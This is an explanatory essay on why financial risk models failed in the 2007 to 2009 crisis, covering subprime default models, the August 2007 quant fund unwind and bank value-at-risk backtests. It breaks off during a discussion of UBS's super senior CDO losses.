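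Borrowers' expectations may add to the instability. People who expect prices to rise may choose a different down payment from people who do not, so the ratio partly reflects their price forecasts, which are more accurate in some years than in others. Kiefer and Mayock also regard this as a case of the Lucas critique, in which borrowers rather than lenders change their behavior.

The third explanation is the most general. It implies that a model fitted to one kind of economy will fail in another even if everyone is careful and honest. It fits the evidence well, except that it cannot easily explain why a model underpredicted defaults on 2001 to 2004 loans while house prices were rising, which is the strongest point in favor of Rajan and colleagues. Gerardi and colleagues, who doubt that securitization was the main cause, concede that their own models often predicted too few defaults. They say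 that lending standards may have slipped in ways the data do not show, or that the model may assume the wrong shape for the relation between house prices and foreclosures, and that no research had yet distinguished between the two possibilities.

### Whether credit scores still ranked borrowers

A lender that monitored only how well its credit scores ranked borrowers by risk might have seen little wrong with them. In Kiefer and Mayock's models, higher FICO scores still went with fewer defaults among 2007 borrowers, the worst cohort. With other characteristics held equal, those with scores from 551 to 650 were 9.7 percentage points less likely to default than those at 550 or below. The difference from the lowest group was 17.2, 22.0 and 30.0 points in the next three score bands, and 36.0 points for scores above 800. For 2004 loans, the difference between the top and bottom groups was 11.6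 points. The gap grew during the crisis mostly because defaults at low scores rose so much.

This evidence is indirect, because Kiefer and Mayock did not report the KS statistic or the AUC.

Unlike a credit score, a complete default model has to weigh the score against other factors. Rajan and colleagues tested how well their model, built on data from 1997 to 2000, predicted which later loans defaulted. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when the predictions don't help at all, was 7 percent in the original data, about 3 percent for 2001 loans and 1 percent for 2006 loans. The test allows for a general rise in defaults, so the decline suggests that the model had also become worse at identifying the riskier loans.

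Loans with small down payments are a likely reason. Gerardi and colleagues found that, until the 2005 cohort, subprime loans with high leverage defaulted about as often as other subprime loans, so any model fitted to those years would have given leverage a small weight. In the model of Rajan and colleagues, the weight even had the wrong sign for borrowers without full documentation, so a smaller down payment slightly lowered the predicted risk. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders in the 1990s had screened such borrowers with particular care, or that the interest rate had absorbed the effect. Either way, a reviewer who read the weights would have had reason to question the model before it was used on 2005 loans.

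### When each check could have raised an alarm

The standard check was also the slowest. A lender that tracked defaults over 24 months had complete results for its 2005 loans only at the end of 2007, and for its 2006 loans only at the end of 2008. A model used in January 2007 was therefore based on complete results only for loans made by January 2005, but was used to predict results up to January 2009, four years later.

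Measuring defaults within 12 months halves the wait for a result. Using Gerardi and colleagues' subprime data, a tester could have fitted a model to the loans of 1999 to 2004 by early 2006, then compared its predictions with each month's new loans as they turned one year old. The model predicted that 4.0 percent of the 2005 cohort would default, while a model refitted to the loans of 2005 and 2006 puts the rate at 7.5 percent. The gap would have been plain by early 2007 at the latest, and some sign of it would have appeared in the oldest 2005 loans during 2006. A lender can shorten the wait further by comparing cohorts at an earlier age, for instance by the share of loans behind on payments after six months, but early results are noisier and miss borrowers who fall behind later.

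Even that warning would have come after lenders had made most of the bad loans. In Massachusetts, subprime lending fell from a peak of 28,464 loans in 2005 to 18,211 in 2006 and 3,021 in 2007. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised the defaults its model predicted for loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, when few new subprime loans were left to rate.

Lenders can check for changes in their applicants without waiting for loan outcomes, but the result depended on which characteristic they tracked. The share of subprime loans with high leverage, meaning at least 90 percent of the house's value or a second mortgage on top, rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to more than 50 percent in 2006. With loans split into high leverage and the rest, the population stability index for that change is about 0.88, far above the usual alarm level of 0.25. FICO scores averaged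 607 for loans made from 1999 to 2004 and 615 for those made in 2005 and 2006. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the index for that shift is about 0.02. A lender that tracked only scores would have seen a stable and slightly improving group of borrowers. One that tracked leverage would have seen the change, but its default model would have predicted hardly any increase in defaults from it.

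The data also contained a sign that some inputs were wrong. Loans recorded at exactly 80 percent of the house's value defaulted more often than loans slightly above 80 percent. If the records were correct, the loans with the lower loan-to-value ratio should have defaulted less often. But borrowers often took out a second mortgage that the records of the first did not mention, so their total debt could be much larger than the recorded loan. The higher default rate at 80 percent already appears in the model fitted to loans from 1999 to 2004, where lowering the ratio from 81.3 to 80 percent raised the predicted default rate for a typical subprime loan from 1.96 to 2.28 percent. A plot of default rates against the ratio could have revealed the problem by early 2006, and a lender could then have searched property records for the missing debts.

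Analysts could estimate losses under falling house prices without waiting for new defaults or predicting when prices would fall. The investment bank's analysts had such an estimate in August 2005, when subprime lending was at its peak, and they could have used the Massachusetts records to check how owners had behaved the last time prices fell.

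## Quantitative stock funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that invested mainly in listed stocks, not mortgages, lost heavily. These funds were market-neutral. They bought some stocks and sold short an equal amount of others, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have affected them little. (Selling a stock short means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less.) Most of the hardest-hit funds chose their positions with quantitative models.

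The funds' large losses began on Tuesday, 7 August, and grew on Wednesday, although the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 0.6 and 1.4 percent on those days. On Thursday the index fell almost 3 percent, and most of the funds lost money again. On Friday the index barely moved, but many of the price moves that had caused the losses sharply reversed. By then many funds had sold part of their holdings to limit their losses, so they missed some of the recovery.

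*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) quotes press reports of the losses. Renaissance Technologies had one of the best records in the industry, but a key fund of its had lost 8.7 percent in August by the end of Thursday. One Highbridge fund was down 18 percent by Wednesday, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20 percent. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30 percent in a week. On 13 August Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors were putting $3 billion into the fund, which had about $3.6 billion left. Two thirds of the new money was Goldman's own, according to InvestmentNews' *Brother, can you spare a billion?*, and its chief financial officer, David Viniar, insisted this was "not a rescue".

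### Twenty-five standard deviations

Viniar also told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such moves would be if daily results followed a normal distribution. A loss of at least three standard deviations would occur about once in three years, and one of at least five about once in 14,000 years. A loss of at least 25 would occur once in 1.3 × 10^135 years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

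Dowd and colleagues dismiss the objection that real returns are not normally distributed. They argue that an event can become far more likely and still be practically impossible. Whether they are right depends on the distribution. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails, a 25-standard-deviation daily loss would occur about once in 300 years. Such losses on several days in a row would still be almost impossible if daily returns were independent.

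Viniar's figure is the size of a move divided by the model's estimate of a typical one, which Goldman's staff had to base on past data. When the result is 25, the estimate was probably much too small. If typical moves had become ten times as large as the model assumed, a 25-standard-deviation day would have been a 2.5-standard-deviation day, which a normal distribution produces about once in eight months. Kay, a British economist, takes Viniar to have meant only that the moves were far larger than anything the firm's risk managers had experienced. Kay (2015), in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, notes that Viniar's successor likewise described the jump in the Swiss franc in January 2015 as a 20-standard-deviation event.

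### Buying yesterday's losers

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy that academics had published in 1990. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight on stock i is

weight_i = −(1/N) × (R_i − R_m)

where R_i is the stock's return yesterday and R_m is the average return of all N stocks.

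Suppose there are three stocks, and yesterday A rose 4 percent, B did not move and C fell 1 percent. The average is +1 percent, so A beat it by three points, while B trailed it by one and C by two. The strategy might then sell short $300 of A and buy $100 of B and $200 of C, though only the proportions matter. If all three stocks rise 5 percent today, it gains $15 on B and C together and loses $15 on A. If A instead falls 1 percent, B does not move and C rises 1 percent, it earns $5.

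Ordinary US rules required at least $300 of capital for these positions, which total $600. At that minimum, the leverage is 2:1 and the return is 1.67 percent. A securities firm under looser rules might need only $75, for leverage of 8:1 and a return of 6.7 percent. Higher leverage increases losses in the same proportion.

The strategy earns money because someone in a hurry to sell pushes a price down too far, and the price then tends to recover. Whoever buys from the hurried seller collects the difference. But if the selling continues for days, the price keeps falling and the buyer loses. This makes the strategy a useful detector of large forced sales. These are its simulated results:

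| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept that leverage all week would have finished down 5.5 percent, while one that cut it to 4:1 on Thursday night would have finished down 14.6 percent, because it would have had only half as much invested when prices recovered.

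Even this simple strategy had a loss of 7.6 standard deviations from Tuesday to Thursday, by Khandani and Lo's calculation. It lost 6.85 percent at 2:1 leverage, and they used its daily standard deviation in 2006, which was 0.52 percent. In 2000 the daily standard deviation was 1.68 percent, which would make the same loss only 2.4 standard deviations. A risk manager using the 2006 data would have thought the loss practically impossible, but with the 2000 data would have expected one as bad every year or two.

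### Falling returns and rising leverage

The strategy had been getting less profitable for more than a decade. The last column below shows the leverage it would have needed to match its average return in 1998 at 2:1 leverage.

| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Sharpe ratio | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 53.87 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 10.62 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 4.17 | 2.6 |
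| 2002 | 0.45% | 7.25 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 11.07 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 4.47 | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 2.79 | 9.0 |

No fund could have earned the simulation's early returns. The simulation ignores trading costs, but its strategy would have required trading about 4,800 stocks every day in 1995. Most of the profit came from the smallest companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Khandani and Lo thought in 2007 that the Sharpe ratios were probably not wrong by a factor of ten. But Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, called the performance "clearly too good to be true" and compared it with that of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, whose Sharpe ratio they put at 0.75 over the same period.

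The downward trend is more credible than the level because trading costs also fell over these years. Khandani and Lo attribute the trend to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. In one large database, stock hedge funds of the relevant types managed more than $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the average fund had grown to $229 million from $62 million in 1994.

Investors still expected the old returns, so managers borrowed more, which raised the risk of each dollar of capital. With leverage of 2:1 in 1998, the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.84 percent. Earning the same return in 2006 required leverage of 7.8:1, which raised the standard deviation to about 2 percent. Khandani and Lo did not observe the funds' actual leverage, but they later wrote that ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were quite common among such funds.

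### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold in a hurry. Perhaps a firm that had lost money on mortgages and other credit in July sold stocks because it could sell them quickly. The timing fits, since firms usually take several business days after a month ends to value their holdings.

The seller closes its positions by selling the stocks it owns and buying back those it has sold short. This pushes the first group's prices down and the second group's up, so every other fund with similar positions loses money on both sides. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, by choice or because their lenders insist, which moves the same prices further. These losses result from crowding, which means that many investors hold similar positions.

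One fund's forced sale can cause losses at other funds with the same positions, even if their shared strategy makes no economic sense. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all of them lose money.

Real funds had better reasons to hold the same stocks, because their researchers searched the same price histories and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap stocks to do better than expensive ones. Many of them also built their portfolios with the same commercial risk software. Backtesting therefore contributed to the crowding, since everyone who tested a promising rule on the same public data saw similarly good results.

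Several details fit the hypothesis. No market news on Tuesday or Wednesday could explain the losses, and a lasting change in what the stocks were worth would not have reversed on Friday. From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy gained 2.5 percent among the smallest tenth of companies, lost 3.5 percent among the largest tenth, and lost between 8 and 9.5 percent in the third, fourth and fifth tenths from the bottom. This pattern fits because big quantitative funds would have concentrated on companies in those three groups, as the smallest are too hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. Goldman also mentioned an increase in overlapping trades in its statement.

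The authors stress that all of this evidence is indirect. They cannot tell whether a lender forced the first sale or whether several managers prudently reduced risk at the same time, without realizing how many others held the same stocks.

### Two unwinds, to the minute

In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for the sales in more detailed data. They ranked the 1,500 stocks in a broad US index by five measures that quantitative funds commonly used. Three compared a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price, and two tracked recent momentum in prices and earnings. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that bought the top tenth of stocks and shorted the bottom tenth.

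The three portfolios of cheap stocks began to decline in early July. A decline alone is weak evidence that funds were selling, so the authors also tested whether a stock's place in the rankings explained how heavily it traded. If funds were selling out of such portfolios, the stocks at both extremes should have traded unusually heavily. The rankings explained at most 5 percent of the variation in trading on any day before July, but more than 10 percent in early August.

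In a finer test based on individual trades, Khandani and Lo divided each day into five-minute intervals and simulated a trader who bought the stocks that had just fallen most and shorted those that had just risen most. This resembles what market makers do, which is stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. The simulated trader gained an average of 0.05 percent per interval on 1 August. The average turned slightly negative on 6 August, fell to −0.19 percent on 8 August, and did not become positive again until 14 August.

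From these data, they identified two bursts of selling. The first ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday, 6 August, and lasted until about 1:00 p.m. The first paper had dated the start of the losses to 7 August. The selling centered on financial stocks. The sellers seem to have held stocks that were cheap relative to book value and shorted stocks with strong earnings momentum.

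The worst losses came two days later, when the rankings explained trading about as well as they had on Monday. Khandani and Lo therefore suspect a second cause. By 2007 many hedge funds acted as market makers, but unlike official market makers they had no duty to keep trading, and some may have withdrawn on 8 August after two days of losses. Positions that the simple daily strategy opened that day and held for five days gained 8.2 percent at 2:1 leverage. A gain that large suggests that few traders had spare capital, though it does not prove that market makers had withdrawn.

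### What the price history could not contain

A strategy backtest assumes that orders from the fund and its many imitators would not have moved prices. The assumption is reasonable for a small fund with an unusual rule. In 2007 it was false for the industry as a whole, because the backtests used prices from 1995 to 2006, when fewer funds followed such rules, with less money and probably less leverage.

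Testing the strategy against the most relevant earlier crisis would have made a careful risk manager feel safer. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and Long-Term Capital Management, a highly leveraged hedge fund that traded mainly bonds, came close to collapse. Other bond funds had to sell quickly, as the stock funds did in August 2007. But the simulated stock strategy lost money on only three of the 21 trading days in August 1998, and its daily returns that month add up to a gain of more than 13 percent at 2:1 leverage. It gained 1 percent on the day Long-Term Capital lost $550 million.

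Khandani and Lo offer three possible reasons for the difference. In 1998, fewer firms traded both bonds and stocks, so losses on one were less likely to force sales of the other. Less money followed the stock strategies then, and the funds may have used less leverage. None of these factors is visible in stock prices. An out-of-time test on 2006 data would not have revealed them either, since the strategy's Sharpe ratio that year was 4.47 before costs.

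A stress test could have shown the danger without predicting when it would arrive. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital, owns $400 of stocks and is short another $400. If a rival's forced sale pushes the stocks it owns down 1.5 percent and the stocks it is short up 1.5 percent, the fund loses $12, or 12 percent of its capital. Its managers can then ask whether their lenders would demand repayment after such a loss, and what their own sales would do to prices. The 1.5 percent is hard to choose because it depends on how much money other funds have in the same positions, which no fund published.

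### Did the models fail?

Khandani and Lo conclude that the week had less to do with a breakdown of the algorithms than with a sudden sale. Their best evidence is what happened next. From 13 to 31 August the simulated strategy gained 2.7 percent at 2:1, or about 0.18 percent a day, slightly more than its average for the year. The pattern it exploited had survived. (Lo was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, AlphaSimplex, and so had some stake in the reputation of quantitative methods.)

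Others blamed the risk models. Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, wrote soon afterward that these models had mostly understated the risks because nobody had calibrated them for quantitative funds "creating our own contagion". James Montier, another market analyst, argued that risk had become endogenous, arising from investors' own behavior rather than outside events. Khandani and Lo accept much of this, writing that quantitative models may have failed because they did not capture such risk, and that it is disingenuous to call a strategy successful except in the face of 25-standard-deviation events.

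The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models. There is fairly good evidence that the model for picking stocks still worked. The model for estimating how much the fund could lose, which managers use to decide how much to borrow, was badly wrong. At 2:1 leverage, the simulated strategy lost less than 7 percent at its worst and recovered most of it within a day. At 8:1, the same trades could ruin a fund whose lenders withdrew credit on Thursday. A fund's survival depends on both decisions, and a backtest of stock selection alone leaves out how much to borrow, which mattered more that week.

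### Signs before August

Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, which ran the Global Equity Opportunities fund, wrote that month that it was not clear there had been any obvious early warning signs. That is too generous, because anyone who split the backtest by year could see returns falling while more money arrived. The average daily return over the whole period was about 0.5 percent, four times the figure for 2007, so it did not show this decline.

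Khandani and Lo found two warning signs in hedge funds' monthly returns that had developed more slowly. Since 2000, stock funds' returns had become more closely correlated with their returns the previous month, which often means that holdings have become harder to sell. Returns had also become more alike across different types of hedge fund. The correlation between stock funds and multi-strategy funds was almost 70 percentage points higher in 2001 to mid-2007 than in 1994 to 2000, a sign that trouble elsewhere could now reach the stock funds.

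The most specific warning came in late July. Khandani and Lo estimated how far trades of a given size moved prices, using the equation

return = c + λ × (sign of trade) × log(dollar value of trade)

where the sign is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and a larger λ means that trades move prices more. By 26 July, λ was about 1.5 times its level on 2 July. By their calculation, a $5,000 trade now moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had at the start of the month. That comparison relies heavily on the logarithm in the equation, so the 50 percent rise in λ is the safer figure. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange also reached a record that week.

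A fund could have calculated all this at the time, but it would have had trouble knowing how to act on it. A similar measure of price impact had also jumped in 1998, in 2000 and after the attacks of September 2001, and the strategy made money in each of those years. The slower signs had been present for years without any harm. Khandani and Lo point out that managers also had a reason to ignore the signs. All funds would be safer if every fund cut its leverage, but a fund that did so alone would earn less than its competitors and might lose its investors before any crisis came.

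## Bank value-at-risk models, 2007 to 2009

From mid-2007, losses at large banks exceeded VaR forecasts far too often. At five big US banks, they did so on 2.7 to 10 percent of days, rather than the expected 1 percent. VaR adapted slowly to rising volatility, a weakness already visible in data from 1998. At UBS, a large Swiss bank, VaR also left out the risk that later caused the largest losses, and a backtest could not reveal this omission until the losses occurred.

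### The warning from 1998

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the VaR forecasts and trading results of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded VaR on only 16 of the 3,640 days in the combined data, while correct models would have produced about 36 such exceptions. At four of the six banks, average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1 percent of days.

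Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Exceptions occurred on 3.6 percent of days in those three months and on about 0.06 percent of days the rest of the time. Some losses far exceeded VaR. At one bank, the excess averaged more than three times VaR itself.

The formal tests barely detected this pattern. The clustering test rejected the models of only two banks, because each bank had few exceptions and the test compares only neighbouring days. One bank had all three of its exceptions within those three months, but no two were on consecutive days, so its clustering statistic was 0.03, close to the best possible result. Marking all six banks' exceptions on one calendar would have made the clustering obvious.

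### Why few exceptions looked like safety

The Basel count penalizes only a VaR that is too low. A bank with no exceptions in a year is in the green zone, as is a bank with the two or three that a correct model should produce. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, listed these one-sided penalties among the causes of overly high VaR. Supervisors had some reason to tolerate an overly high VaR, since it means more capital. But whether VaR is high enough in a crisis depends on whether it rises when risk does, which a year with no exceptions doesn't show.

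UBS had the cleanest record. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a 2007 trade-press article, the bank's exceptions in the third quarter of that year were its first since 1998. A correct model would have had about 20 exceptions in the roughly 2,000 trading days from 1999 to 2006, and the chance of it having none is roughly one in 500 million. Kupiec's test, which also rejects models with too few exceptions, gives a statistic of 40 against a cut-off of 3.84. The record was therefore strong evidence that UBS's VaR did not measure the 1 percent loss, yet the Basel count gave the bank the lowest multiplier.

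Part of the excess came from how banks added up their risks. Some calculated separate VaRs for groups of positions, and the rules required them to add the separate figures for major categories of risk. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $6 million on currencies and $8 million on interest rates. If the two risks are independent and normally distributed, the combined VaR is √(6² + 8²) = $10 million, but the sum is $14 million.

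Fee income probably mattered more, because it counted toward a bank's reported trading result but not toward its VaR. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis, and its data allow a rough estimate of the effect. Four of the banks had long enough records before June 2007 to be included below. Each bank's figures are in standard deviations of its own trading results over the whole period.

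| Bank, before June 2007 | Average VaR | Actual 1% loss | 1% loss plus average daily profit | Days with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.0% |

VaR averaged about twice the actual 1 percent loss at three of the banks and 3.5 times at the fourth. The fourth column shows what the 1 percent loss would have been without the average daily profit, treating all of that profit as fees and similar income. On that basis, VaR was only 8 to 27 percent too high. The calculation overstates the effect of fees, because some of the profit came from the positions themselves. O'Brien and Szerszen say only that fees explain at least some of the excess, but the calculation suggests that much of the banks' apparent caution came from comparing VaR with trading results that included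 fees.

The fees protected the banks against ordinary losses but did not grow with volatility. At bank 1, average daily profit was 38 percent of VaR before the crisis and 6 percent during it.

### Five banks in the crisis

From June 2007, all five banks had far too many exceptions. The last two columns show how often losses exceeded the forecasts of two simpler models. O'Brien and Szerszen fitted these models to the previous two years of each bank's trading results, without using information about the bank's positions.

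| Bank, from June 2007 | Average VaR as a share of the actual 1% loss | Exceptions, bank's VaR | Exceptions, historical simulation | Exceptions, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 8% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 78% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 30% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 53% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

An exception rate of 10 percent means 40 exceptions instead of four over 400 trading days, roughly the period from June 2007 to the end of 2008. The true rates were probably higher because fees continued to offset some of the losses.

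At banks 1, 3 and 5, average VaR rose to about twice its earlier level or more, and a higher VaR still tended to precede a day with a larger profit or loss. At banks 2 and 4, VaR stayed in a narrow range and had no significant relation to the size of the next day's profit or loss.

Over the whole period, the exception rate differed significantly from 1 percent at only one bank, because too few exceptions before June 2007 offset too many afterward. For example, a bank with two exceptions in 1,100 quiet days and 14 in 400 crisis days has an overall rate of 1.07 percent, which would pass any coverage test. All five banks' models failed the clustering test, however, because nearly all of their exceptions came in the crisis.

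When run on the crisis period alone, the clustering tests showed no significant clustering at bank 2, although it had the most exceptions. Its VaR was so low throughout that exceptions could come at any time, and evenly spread exceptions do not count as clusters. A tester therefore needs to check both the number of exceptions and their clustering, and to do so separately for calm and volatile periods.

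### How a long window delays VaR

Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation, and a fourth used a version that gave recent volatility more influence. The banks used between one and five years of past market data, about three on average. Some updated the data daily and others only once a quarter, so the data were about a month old on average.

Suppose a portfolio's daily returns are normally distributed, and the bank calculates 99 percent VaR by historical simulation over the last 500 days. If daily volatility suddenly triples, VaR on the first day is still 2.33 times the old standard deviation but only 0.78 times the new one. At the new volatility, losses exceed that level on about 22 percent of days.

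VaR then rises slowly because it depends on roughly the five worst losses in the window. After 50 days, nearly all five come from the volatile period, so VaR is close to the fifth-worst loss of those 50 days, and losses exceed it on about 10 percent of days. After 250 days, it is close to the fifth-worst loss of 250, and losses exceed it on about 2 percent of days. The rate returns to 1 percent only after 500 days, when the last calm day has left the window. With a three-year window, the rate would still be about 3 percent after 250 days.

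This bank should expect about 16 exceptions in the first 250 days. If its market data are a month old, VaR does not react in the first month, and the expected number of exceptions rises to about 20.

The problem would show up fairly quickly in the Basel count, since the bank should expect its tenth exception, the start of the red zone, after about 70 trading days. But the penalty would be too small, because moving from the green zone to the red raises the multiplier by only a third, from 3 to 4, while an accurate VaR would be three times as high.

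The assumed change in volatility is realistic. The standard deviation of daily trading results roughly tripled at banks 1, 3 and 5. It rose by a factor of 16 at bank 2 and a factor of 7 at bank 4, mostly because of a few very large losses.

Shortening the window from two years of trading results to one helped the simple historical simulation somewhat. The share of crisis days with exceptions fell from 6.8 to 3.4 percent at bank 2 and from 5.1 to 3.9 percent at bank 5. It did not fall at banks 1 and 4, and the exceptions remained clustered.

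### What GARCH improved

O'Brien and Szerszen's GARCH model, which reacts faster because it gives recent shocks more weight, has this form:

r_t = a0 + a1 × r_(t−1) + ε_t

σ²_t = b0 + b1 × σ²_(t−1) + b2 × ε²_(t−1)

Here r_t is the bank's trading result on day t, ε_t is the part the model did not predict, and σ²_t is the variance of that part. With a normal distribution, VaR is 2.33 × σ_t minus the expected result. The b2 term raises the variance after a large unexpected result, and the b1 term carries much of that increase into the following days.

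Suppose b0 is 0.02, b1 is 0.90 and b2 is 0.08, which gives a variance of 1 in calm markets. When volatility triples, the average squared surprise rises from 1 to 9. The next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.72 = 1.64, and after ten days it is about 5.2. The table compares the resulting exception rates with those in the earlier example.

| Trading days since volatility tripled | Historical simulation, 500 days | GARCH |
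|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 5% | 2% |
| 250 | 2% | 2% |

In the GARCH column, every squared surprise equals the new average, so the column is smoother than reality. With these fixed weights, the model also never quite reaches the new volatility level. A bank could close the remaining gap by re-estimating the weights as new data arrived.

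On real data, the improvement was clear but smaller. At the five banks, GARCH had exceptions on 2.4 to 3.4 percent of crisis days, and these clustered significantly only at bank 4. It was also accurate before the crisis, with exception rates of 0.7 to 1.1 percent. The largest gains were at banks 2 and 4. The difference was small at bank 3, and the bank's own VaR did slightly better at bank 5.

The 1998 data had suggested the same. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that at four of the five banks with exceptions, the GARCH VaR was 80 to 250 percent higher in August to October than in the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20 and +30 percent. GARCH still had 20 exceptions in those months, compared with the banks' 14, because its VaR had started much lower. The advantage of GARCH was that it gave about the same protection against large losses with less capital in calm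 times.

### Where GARCH still failed

Even with GARCH, exceptions in the crisis were two to three times as common as they should have been. GARCH also overreacted to single huge losses, predicting high volatility for days afterward that often did not come. The higher its forecast, the more it tended to overestimate the size of the next day's profit or loss, especially at banks 2 and 4.

The GARCH model also failed to predict the largest losses, because no model that estimates volatility from recent results can predict a sudden loss after ordinary days. The loss on bank 2's worst day exceeded the bank's own VaR by 26.5 standard deviations and the GARCH forecast by 26.6.

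Changing the assumed distribution did not solve the problem. O'Brien and Szerszen tried three versions of GARCH that give extreme days a higher probability than the normal distribution does. All three reduced exceptions somewhat at banks 1, 3 and 5 but increased them at banks 2 and 4. With a Student t distribution, bank 2 had exceptions on 7.1 percent of days, about twice the rate with the normal distribution. When a model allows for occasional extreme losses, such a loss is weaker evidence that volatility has risen, so the model raises its next forecasts by less.

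They also tried a model that allows for sudden jumps in the bank's results. It adapted slowly because jumps are rare, so estimating how often they happen requires a long history.

Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, had a similar weakness. One GARCH-based estimate of it was fairly close before the crisis, but during the crisis it was 17 to 45 percent below the banks' average loss on such days.

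### Why banks did not simply switch

A large bank's VaR covers tens of thousands of positions and several thousand market prices and rates. Berkowitz and O'Brien doubted that anyone could estimate GARCH models for all of them and how they move together. Applying GARCH to the bank's total result is easy, but it doesn't show which positions cause the risk, so managers can't use it to decide what to sell. It also reflects the positions the bank used to hold. Both studies suggest, as a compromise, that the bank calculate what today's positions would have earned on each past day and apply GARCH to that series.

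Berkowitz and O'Brien point out that capital rules also kept VaR from adjusting quickly by requiring it to reflect at least a year of market volatility.

A drawback of fast-moving VaRs is that if they all jump on the same day, every bank may have to sell at once to stay within its limits, as the stock funds seem to have done in August 2007. The five banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this caused much forced selling, because the increase took months. By the same reasoning, a general switch to GARCH could have made forced selling worse, though none of this evidence tests that.

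### Exceptions at named banks

O'Brien and Szerszen had to keep their banks anonymous, but some banks disclosed their exceptions. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* collected these figures for the third quarter of 2007. The expected numbers assume a correct model and 63 trading days.

| Bank | Loss level of VaR | Exceptions, third quarter | Expected | Exceptions earlier in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
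| UBS | 1% | 16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Credit Suisse | 1% | 7 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Bear Stearns | 5% | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lehman Brothers | 5% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

UBS had enough exceptions in a single quarter to put it in the red zone. Credit Suisse had nine exceptions since January, which put it at least at the top of the yellow zone. The three US investment banks reported a 5 percent VaR, which losses should exceed about once a month, so their figures are less alarming than they look beside the Swiss ones. If exceptions are independent from day to day, a correct model would have five or more in about one quarter in five, so Goldman's count is weak evidence that its model was faulty. A correct model would have ten or more, as Bear Stearns did, in about one quarter in 900.

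Lehman had as many exceptions as a correct model implies, and it went bankrupt a year later. In the first half of 2007, a 5 percent VaR should have produced about six exceptions at each bank, but these three banks had only two in total. Their VaRs had also been high in the calm months.

### Risks that VaR left out

UBS's 16 exceptions had another cause besides slow adaptation. The bank wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's summary of its investigation. About $21.7 billion of that was on super senior CDOs, of which UBS had held $50 billion before the crisis.

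A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools other securities, in this case mostly claims on US mortgages, and pays its investors in a fixed order. Super senior investors are paid first, so they lose money only after losses have wiped out everyone below them. The rating agencies gave the super senior claims their highest rating, AAA, and these claims paid correspondingly low interest.

The danger was that the claims inside a CDO could all fail together. Suppose every claim in the pool begins to lose money when losses on the underlying mortgages reach 10 percent, and is worthless at 15 percent. The super senior investors then lose nothing if mortgage losses are 8 percent, but lose everything if they are 17 percent, the figure that an investment bank's analysts had calculated in 2005 for a fall in house prices. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission says more generally that the layers below the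 super senior one can erode suddenly in a falling market, so an AAA rating on a CDO is not equivalent to one on a government bond.

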